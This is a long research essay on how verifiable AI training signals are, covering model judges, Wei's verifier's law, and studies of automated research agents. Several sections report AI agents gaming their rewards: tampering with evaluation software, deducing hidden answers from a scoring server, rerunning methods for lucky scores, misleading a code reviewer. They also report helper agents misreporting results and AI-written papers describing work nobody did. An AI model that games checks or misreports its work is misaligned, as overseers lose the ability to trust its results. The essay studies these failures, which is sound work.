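The reviewer scores correct papers above wrong ones written in the same tone, but it rewards a confident tone, which is a matter of taste, more than correctness. Training therefore makes the writer more likely to produce confident mistakes and less likely to produce cautious, correct papers. Once every paper sounds confident, correctness affects the scores again, but the writer no longer writes cautiously even where the evidence calls for it.

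Retraining the reviewer model on the writer model's new papers helps only if someone supplies independent verdicts on them. If the reviewer learns from its own earlier scores, the two models can increasingly agree without the papers improving.

The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks this kind of training may show in GPT-6.2 Astra, a current product. His impression, from use rather than measurement, is that the model is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

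### When model judges work

The strongest argument for model judges is that judging can be easier than producing. Many readers can tell which of two stories is better without being able to write either. Motwani and colleagues turn this into a quantity they can measure:

gap = average quality of the story a model picks from N of its own − average quality of a single story

If the gap is positive, the model can recognise better stories than it usually writes. In a test of this, two small Qwen3 models each wrote several stories per prompt, compared every pair and picked the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with others. The chosen stories won more than half the time, even when the Qwen3 model had only two to pick from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the bigger model.

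Training on such judgements worked only with precautions. When the researchers used a fixed rubric and had the judge score each story separately, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not steadily improve. In another test, when they trained on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

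They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps, before the model could learn to exploit the old ones. The newest criterion got half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the other half. The judge was a frozen copy of the original model, and it compared stories instead of scoring them. In a group of eight, a story that beat five of the other seven on a criterion earned 5/7, or 0.71, for it.

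Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's to the original's 70.5% of the time. The training used no human feedback or stronger model. GPT-5.2, not the annotators, compared the new method with training on a fixed rubric, and chose the new method's stories 71.4% of the time. The measured improvement over the original model varied by judge. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories in 69.3% of comparisons and Claude 4.5 Opus in 59.2%.

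Comparing answers helped most where quality was a matter of taste. On a second fiction benchmark, the full method beat the original model in 73.9% of comparisons. It won 69.6% without the gradual introduction of criteria, and 55.7% when answers were scored separately instead of compared. On HealthBench, separate scores improved the result by 13.4%, nearly as much as comparisons (14.6%), while a fixed rubric improved it by 8.3%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria, because a judge can check whether a single answer lists the side effects of a treatment, but needs a comparison to decide how good a plot is.

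A judge that shares people's tastes is well suited to fiction, because their enjoyment is close to the goal of a story. It is less suited to research reports, which can please every reader and still be false.

For factual work, it may be better to train the judge against a strong check. Suppose a developer has thousands of proofs in ordinary language, each with a faithful Lean translation that the kernel has accepted or rejected. The developer can reward a judge for predicting, from the ordinary-language proof, whether the kernel accepted the translation. The judge can then grade proofs that nobody has translated, including its own. But its error rate is known only for proofs like those it was trained on, and a model trained to write proofs that the judge accepts will tend to produce flawed ones that get through. To limit this, the developer has to keep translating a sample of the new proofs,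 checking them with the kernel, and retraining the judge on the results.

Some judges are trained on labels that no strong check has confirmed. Yu and colleagues trained a judge that reached 95.0% accuracy on individual criteria, but the labels came from several leading models, so the figure mainly measures agreement with those models.

Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they always make the same mistakes. The panel in the rubric study was closer to the second case. Its unanimous verdicts had F1 scores of 80.5% in medicine and 80.3% in science against the experts' labels, slightly below the scores of its best single member. This fits the earlier finding that nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent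 votes. Some of the panel's disagreement with the experts may arise because the experts don't always agree with one another.

Giving judges more evidence may help more than adding judges. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a 12-week experiment in which 936 AI agents each published a study and criticised one another's work. Agents that evaluated only the text of the papers often overlooked errors in the experimental code. One of the laboratories then set up a journal that ran the code and data behind each submission, which caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed from the text alone.

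## Why strong checks are scarce

Developers who train a model on a judge's opinion usually have nothing better. A common argument for why this keeps happening goes as follows:

1. Training at scale needs a signal that is right, fast, cheap and hard to game.
2. Such a signal exists only where people can specify success in advance and observe it soon.
3. Most useful tasks fail at least one of these conditions.
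4. Developers therefore have to use weak signals for most useful tasks.

Premise 1 is too strict, since one model learned mathematics well even when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The reward signal only has to favour correct work on average, as long as the model can't learn to trigger the signal's errors. The other premises need more examination.

### Verifier's law

In 2025 Wei condensed the argument into what he calls verifier's law, which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By "easy to verify" he means that a task has five properties:

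- Objective truth: people agree on which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes seconds.
- Scalability: many checks can run at once.
- Low noise: the verdict closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei finds all five in one of AlphaEvolve's problems, fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one. Many tasks have only some of them. Rough scores for five tasks, some of which are debatable, might be:

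| Task | Objective truth | Speed | Scalability | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition proof, written in Lean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bug fix, checked by tests | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Catalyst's yield | Yes | No (hours) | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Literature review, graded by experts | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Claim that a diet improves health | Partly | No (years) | No | No | Yes |

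Even the Lean proof lacks a continuous score, because it either passes or fails. Wei answers that averaging many passes and fails produces one. That works for measuring a model, but GRPO still provides no training signal on a problem that the model always fails. Replacing the experts with a model judge would make the literature review quick to grade, but would introduce new errors that a writer could exploit.

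Wei's list doesn't include resistance to gaming. A check with low noise on a model's current solutions may become noisy once the model is trained against it. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) therefore proposes a shorter list: a signal should be scalable, faithful to what the user wants, and robust under training. *The Verification Horizon* argues that most checks meet only two of these criteria. Software tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what users want. Model judges are scalable and more faithful but easier to exploit, and expert review doesn't scale. Ding and colleagues rank human experts below citation checks, so they would presumably dispute that expert review is robust.

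### Five causes

Sometimes nobody can define success in advance. A customer who asks for an attractive website can reject an ugly one but can't list every requirement beforehand. According to the Qwen Team, people often notice a missing requirement only when they see work that violates it. Bug fixes have the same problem in a milder form. Some of the tasks the team examined relied on private Slack discussions that the agent couldn't read, and some tests required the code to reproduce the original programmer's typos.

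In other cases the truth doesn't exist yet, as with the result of a future election or a clinical trial that hasn't been run. The specification may be perfectly clear, but no one can check an answer against the outcome until it happens.

Delay is a problem even when a test is already under way. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to evaluate. If each step of a training run had to wait for a five-year trial, 100 steps would take 500 years, even if each step ran many trials in parallel.

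Some checks are quick but expensive to repeat. A crash test takes only a moment but destroys a car, which is one reason engineers simulate most crashes. Testing eight designs for each of 1,000 training tasks would destroy 8,000 cars.

Finally, some claims are hard to check because they interpret results instead of predicting them. Ding and colleagues describe automated laboratories that vary the composition of a thin film and measure its electrical conductivity. The measurement confirms the conductivity of that sample but not the laboratory's theory of how structure affects conductivity, particularly for compositions outside the range it searched. Questions with numerical answers are easier to check. TerraBench, a benchmark for Earth science agents, accepts numbers within a set tolerance and also checks intermediate steps.

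Investment can make checks cheaper, and effort can improve a specification. People can test an interpretation if they can derive a prediction from it that rival interpretations don't share. Delay is much harder to remove, because when an outcome isn't available yet, people can only wait for it or estimate it.

Nobody has counted how many useful tasks these obstacles affect, so premise 3 is based on examples. Ding and colleagues found that much of the literature on research agents relies on signals from the lower half of their ranking, while the strongest checks are concentrated in fields such as theorem proving, equation fitting and simulated engineering. Their finding describes what developers have used so far, and developers may be able to build more.

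Premise 2 holds for strong checks but not for every useful signal, because people can recognise success that they couldn't specify. The Qwen Team trained models on feedback from users of its coding agents and improved results on five internal benchmarks, in one case by 13.3 percentage points. User feedback is well informed, but it is still a weak signal because it is an opinion of the work.

### Is checking easier than producing?

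How much verifier's law matters depends on how many tasks are easier to check than to do. A Sudoku is much faster to check than to solve. But Wei also points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it.

Many people's intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from computer science, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. In a long-running online debate among AI safety researchers, the sceptics object that this is little evidence about tasks in general, because NP contains only problems that are easy to check. Their counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every possible program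 whether it stops.

The optimists reply that a customer doesn't need a procedure for every possible program. A customer who asks for a program that stops, and gets one too complicated to understand, can ask for a simpler one. The customer can also ask for evidence. Showing that 8,051 is the product of exactly two primes takes some work, but it takes almost none if the person who chose the number also supplies 83 and 97, and the difference is enormous for numbers hundreds of digits long.

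Asking for evidence works well when the producer is honest. An adversary will look for work that seems acceptable but isn't, and the checker has to search all of it to find a single hidden flaw. The optimists answer that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, so one AI system could search for flaws in another's work and people could confirm what it finds. One optimist found that lay readers can usually see the trick when shown it in contests where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code.

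The sceptics object that confirming one flaw doesn't rule out others, and that flaws too subtle for anyone to recognise would never appear in the evidence. The optimists suggest looking for flaws that take an expert 10 or 100 hours to recognise. If those are rare, unrecognisable ones probably are too.

Much of the disagreement over how hard checking is disappears once the task is specified. It is often easy to confirm that a particular flaw exists but hard to rule out every flaw, and an adversary makes ruling them out harder. Reinforcement learning can create this adversarial pressure without the model intending it, because training reinforces whatever passes the check.

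In the Qwen Team's training records, about 60% of one model's attempts at software tasks passed the tests. The agent retrieved the existing solution in 4% of attempts, and 72% of those passed, so training would tend to reinforce retrieval. When it tampered with the evaluation software, only 41% of attempts passed, perhaps because agents tamper mostly when they are stuck. The team then filtered out faulty tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour for shortcuts. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks resolved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share resolved without cheating rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

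The team concludes that for coding agents, checking work reliably has become harder than producing it, and that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as models improve. Its experiments support the second conclusion, but they don't directly compare the effort of checking and producing.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open mathematical problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long, and Hindustan Times (2026), in *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, expects mathematicians to need years to work out exactly what they achieve. Where the AI also supplies a Lean proof, people only have to check the formal statement. That statement is nine lines long for one of the most important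 results, which concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function.

### Is the law circular?

Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he notes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would be unlikely to become popular, which weakens the evidence. Suppose AI had mastered half of all tasks, regardless of how easy they were to check. Researchers would still see AI solve one benchmark after another, because benchmarks contain only checkable tasks, and would have no comparable record of its progress on other tasks.

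The prediction that AI will solve every solvable, easily verified task is also hard to refute because it has no deadline. Wei does give a timeframe for problems with all five properties, which he expects AI to solve "in the next few years".

A fairer test would use tasks chosen for reasons other than ease of grading. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems partly does this, since it includes problems that mathematicians find meaningful and doesn't select them for being hard for AI. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, recently solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release alone covered 90 of the problems that AI systems rank as the top 500 in mathematics.

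Verifier's law predicts such rapid progress in the field with the best checks. But mathematics is also unusual in that it needs no laboratory, and an AI system can do the entire job by reasoning. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that theoretical computer science, another purely deductive subject, has also had a run of major AI results, while physics still depends on experiments to choose between theories. Deductive subjects might have advanced first even if nobody had trained a model with a proof checker, and these numbers can't show which explanation is right.

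Comparing results within mathematics removes some of these differences. A counterexample is often much easier to check than a general proof, so on a simple reading of the law, AI should do especially well at finding counterexamples. Counterexamples made up 78 of the 372 results (21%) in OpenAI's release. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the problems OpenAI posed had a counterexample to find, but it shows that AI's success in mathematics doesn't come mainly from the results that are easiest to check.

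Formal checks also covered only part of that release. Hindustan Times reported formal proofs for 127 of the 372 problems, while Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the commentator thezvi infers from the model's published reasoning that it spent much of its effort checking its own work. If so, it could often find a good proof without an outside check on that problem, although strong checks may have helped it learn to do so. Outside checks still added something, since the three papers OpenAI soon withdrew were all from the group without Lean proofs.

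We might learn more about the law from the agents' failures than from their successes. OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems but hasn't published the ones they couldn't solve, so outsiders can't test whether those were harder to check.

A list of open problems also leaves out research that begins without a precise question, because mathematicians have to specify a problem before they can list it. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*, by a mathematician with 45 years' experience, gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that made faster MRI scans possible. Its inventors had to ask the right questions before they could prove anything, and the mathematician doubts that current AI models would have asked them.

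### Doing the work in advance

People can make some tasks easier to check by doing work in advance. *Rethinking Verifiability* notes that without an answer key, checking the answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it. But once somebody has solved the problem, that answer can be used to check millions of attempts during training.

For software, the Qwen Team builds checks from repairs that programmers have already made:

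1. A program takes a past change to a project and separates the repair from its tests.
2. It restores the project to its state before the repair.
3. An AI agent sets up the software and writes a script that runs the tests.
4. The script must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. If it doesn't, the agent revises it.

This shows that the tests can tell one broken version from one correct version, but not that they match the written task. The team therefore had another agent inspect each task. Measured against human labels, the agent's F1 scores were 91% to 95% for recognising clear instructions, but only 75% to 81% for recognising tests that matched them. The best result on matching required access to the original repair and took the agent an average of 27 steps per task.

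Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty. Developers who select difficult tasks for training are therefore especially likely to pick up broken ones. After filtering, training produced better results on two public benchmarks and similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

Answer keys can extend beyond mathematics and code, but training with them takes data and computation. General-Reasoner, a project that covers many subjects, used 230,000 questions with checkable answers and about 1,500 hours of GPU time to train one small model. *RLPR* (2025) avoids the need for a program that compares answers. After the model reasons about a question, the training software calculates the probability the model assigns to the stored answer and uses it as the reward, so reasoning that makes the stored answer more likely gets a higher reward. This helps when a correct answer can take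 many forms, but it still requires a stored answer.

Developers can also build artificial tasks, as in *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of reasoning environments with automatic checks. Once someone has written an environment, each further exercise takes little work. But solving a puzzle is rarely useful in itself, so the effort is worthwhile only if the model learns something it can use elsewhere.

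### Theories that wait for a test

Some great scientific theories could not have been checked quickly, however much people prepared. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, which is called stellar parallax. Aristarchus proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, but the stars are so far away that nobody detected the shift until Friedrich Bessel measured it in 1838. His star shifts about a third of an arcsecond to either side, roughly the width of a small coin seen from 13 kilometres. For some 2,000 years, a check based on parallax would have rejected the correct theory.

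Rewarding accurate predictions wouldn't have solved the problem, because the Sun-centred model that Copernicus published in 1543 predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. Rewarding simplicity wouldn't have helped much either, since Copernicus also needed many small corrective circles.

A rule for what to do when a prediction fails is just as hard to write. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and calculated where an unseen planet must be. Astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, they looked for another unseen planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. A training reward that favoured keeping Newton's theory would have led to the right answer for Uranus but the wrong one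 for Mercury.

But astronomers accepted that the Earth moves before 1838. In 1610 Galileo began observing the phases of Venus, which ruled out Ptolemy's system. They did not rule out Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Kepler's elliptical orbits then made predictions much more accurate, and Newton explained the ellipses. By 1729 James Bradley had found a different yearly shift in the positions of stars, caused by the Earth's motion. An AI system could earn rewards for passing partial tests like these, but somebody would have to decide how much each should count, and capable astronomers disagreed about that at the time.

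The history is good evidence against training a model directly on the eventual success of grand theories, but weaker evidence that a model could never produce one. Einstein had no earlier series of scientific revolutions to practise on. Scientists learn from exercises and short experiments, then apply what they learn to questions that nobody can yet answer. If models can do the same, they could get around much of the shortage of checks.

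### Does skill carry over?

Skill carries over between different kinds of checkable task. In *REASONING GYM*, training a small Qwen model on algorithmic puzzles, with no algebra or geometry problems, improved its algebra score by 29.1% and its geometry score by 22.3%. Training on games improved the algebra score by 21.8%.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether skill also carries over to open-ended conversation, which has no answer key. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, using the same algorithm, and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward model had learned from human preferences and never saw a stored answer. The first two score columns below give the percentage of problems solved, and the last two show how often a model judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a reference model:

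| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Answer key | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

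The model trained on maths with an answer key became much better at conversation, but it still scored far below the model trained on conversation. More checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner, with 46 times as many prompts, scored about the same as the maths-trained model on both chat benchmarks.

The starting model had not been trained as an assistant, so some of its improvement from maths training may come from learning to give complete answers rather than from transferred reasoning. Yin and colleagues checked for a similar effect in mathematics and found that badly formatted answers explained little of the gain there.

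The results in the other direction fit less well with verifier's law. A model trained on conversation, with only a learned reward model's scores as its reward, nearly matched the maths-trained model on MATH500. On harder competition problems, the maths-trained model, which was rewarded using an answer key, scored 14.3% and the other 11.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning to some extent. Other weak signals have done worse. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, all four models did worse in mathematics when trained on a model judge's verdicts than when trained with a rule-based checker. Yin and colleagues' runs also lasted only 60 rounds, which gave the models little time to discover the reward model's mistakes.

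The chat scores are also model judgements, so they may favour the same kinds of answer as the reward model. After correction for length and formatting, the conversation-trained model still scored 77.0 on Arena-Hard, against 62.8 for the maths-trained one. But that correction can't remove any shared bias towards plausible wrong answers. Measuring whether maths training improves a model's choice of research questions would be harder still, because the researchers would first need a reliable way to grade the questions.

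## What research agents achieve with and without an outside check

Research includes some problems that a program can score and many that only an expert can judge. Agents have attempted both kinds, and their results give some idea of how much they depend on an outside check, one whose verdict the agent doesn't produce itself.

Most published research agents come with little that would let anyone else check their results. For their survey, Ding and colleagues screened 125 candidate works, kept 35 and coded 26 from the full text. Of these, 24 describe systems that actually run. The survey records what the developers made public:

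| Disclosure | Share of systems | Number implied |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 83% | 20 of 24 |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 38% | 9 of 24 |
| Any method of checking novelty | 38% | 9 of 24 |

A seed fixes the random choices in a run, and a trace records what the system did. With neither, another researcher can run the code but may get a different result, and can't tell whether the published result was typical or the best of many.

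Nine of the systems work in a closed loop, in which results feed into the next step without a person intervening. Seven of these loops only rerun the system's own procedure mechanically. The developers of an eighth claim that its loop is validated, but nothing outside the system confirms this. Only CAMEO, the X-ray system that predates language-model agents, has a loop validated from outside.

These figures describe what developers disclosed, and some developers may have checked novelty without mentioning it. Classifying the systems also took judgement, and a second rater, working from abstracts, agreed with the first on a system's level of autonomy only 50% of the time. They agreed more often on which materials the developers had released, so the figure for released code is more reliable than the count of nine closed loops. The survey mostly covers AI research, with only a few systems from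 fields such as chemistry.

Counting disclosures can't show what agents would achieve with a good in-loop check. For that, someone has to give them one.

### Weak teachers and strong students

A problem is outcome-gradable if a program can score success regardless of the researcher's method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents one such problem from Anthropic's research. The agents had to find out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This stands in for a problem people may face later, when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

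In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. A small model, the teacher, labelled the training examples and made many mistakes. A model eight times as large, the student, had to learn from those labels without inheriting the mistakes. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

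The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it trains on the correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 65% has a PGR of 0.25, and one that scores 79% has a PGR of 0.95.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. They proposed methods, trained students and sent the students' predictions to a separate server, which held the correct labels and returned a score, the performance gap recovered (PGR). The best method reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, or 800 agent-hours, and the whole effort cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23.

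One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, used no labels to search the student's internal activity for a pattern that separated good replies from bad ones. It then trained mostly on examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying such methods took them far less time than inventing them would have.

The comparison with the two researchers gives the agents an advantage, because the agents could invent new methods while the researchers were tuning existing ones. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions and were scored on the same test examples each time, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting those examples.

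Results on other data are therefore more informative. The method with the highest PGR also worked on two new datasets, which involved judging solutions to maths and coding problems. The researchers could adjust its settings but not change the method. Another of the agents' methods worked on maths but failed on code, where the untrained student's guesses, which it relied on, were much less accurate.

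They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how often the teacher's labels are wrong for each kind of example and corrects them. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did a poor job of drawing out the larger model's existing knowledge, but they also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the models and datasets on which the agents found them.

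The agents also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some exploited accidental correlations between the data and the correct labels, and some picked runs that had scored well by luck. Others worked out hidden answers from the server's replies, or found the answers without using the teacher at all. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours.

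Wen and colleagues chose the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest to game. On maths and code, some shortcuts worked even on the separate test questions, which were meant to differ from the training data but contained the same accidental patterns. Success on an entirely new dataset is better evidence that a method is sound.

People supplied the test and also gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches and ended with a lower PGR. But prescribing a detailed workflow made the agents do worse.

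### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later study from the same programme by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, has a better-protected test. Agents retrained small models to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. These included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, write up a proposed method and submit its code to another model for approval. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, whose test questions the agent never saw. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

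gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agent's overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 43%. If one of the three doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark.

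According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The researchers withheld one benchmark for each failure, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The improvements also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the result did not generalise.

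Another test used Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations that might tempt another to misbehave and a model judge grades the conversation. The retrained models did better on almost every type of failure. Model judges, which some of the benchmarks also use, give only a weak signal, so the evaluator was not always a strong check even though the agents did not control it.

The scores on the original benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods had random errors in their scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would appear about 5 points better than it was. This affects the withheld benchmarks less, because the agents never optimised for them.

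Anthropic's summary is too generous when it also says that the agents corrected all ten failures without degrading the models' capabilities. The evaluator rejected a method only if there was strong evidence that a capability had declined, and with 200 to 300 questions per test, it could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this check can rule out a collapse in capabilities but can't show that they are unchanged.

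For a human baseline, 28 safety researchers, each with at least a year's experience, had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method performed only 20% better when compared with the best human proposal instead of the average.

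The agents saw how their proposals scored and revised them about 150 times, which the researchers couldn't do, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest. It does suggest that cheap repeated testing can make up for a lack of expertise. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150. Starting agents from the human proposals made no difference to the agents' final scores.

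Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, to look for cheating. It found attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had rerun the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others had imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the model that approved their code. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and none was the reported winner.

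The true rate may be higher, because monitors can miss cheating, as those in the impossible coding tasks often did. Anthropic thinks this monitor caught most of it, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising for Petri itself, so this result is weaker evidence of real improvement than the tests on withheld benchmarks.

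### Two rejected papers

AI research requires deciding which experiments would answer a question and recognising when an approach has failed, as well as improving benchmark scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper without the paper, and the researchers who wrote it then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

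The two papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One examined the personas, or characters, that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the kind it can handle reliably.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, an additional GPU budget and full web access. Both ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. The researchers intervened to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

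The personas paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6 and the tables paper scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well, repairing faulty GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers were also impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and found their early hypotheses sensible.

According to the logs, both agents discarded promising ideas after only small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The tables agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail. The agent had more than 100 hours left but never started again with a new approach.

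The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they could see how much remained and the researchers had encouraged them to use it. They also lost track of instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. NeurIPS could have rejected them for that alone, without review.

A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft, seeing only the finished paper, and the agents could also consult three AI reviewing tools. The copy's reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews mixed serious faults with trivial ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

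Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviews could help train better research agents. But they can't tell whether the reviewer recognises good work, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make the papers more attractive. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case. Other agents did worse on open-ended problems in the Carnegie Mellon test that Inc. Russia describes. GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, failed about 114 of 135 papers on integrity, most often because they described work that nobody had done.

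### How much two papers can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and both reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon begin to improve itself explosively, which could have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted the logs.

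The team tried to limit these biases by including collaborators with different views and releasing much of the evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they would also like people who disagree with them to join the core team in future. Bias is unlikely to fully explain the rejections, since anyone can confirm that a paper is too long or that its conclusion doesn't follow from its experiments.

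The lack of a human comparison is a more serious problem. Nobody gave a capable researcher the same question, budget and six days, and the original research had taken months. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not instead report that they had made too little progress, which may have encouraged them to present failed attempts as findings.

To test whether OpenClaw was the cause, the team repeated the tables task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. This agent used more realistic data, but it again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. It had little money left by the time it had a candidate worth testing on a larger scale.

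### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's evaluations cover newer models and shorter tasks. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement.

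Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The program had run correctly, so a test of the code alone might not have caught the mistake.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations had. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

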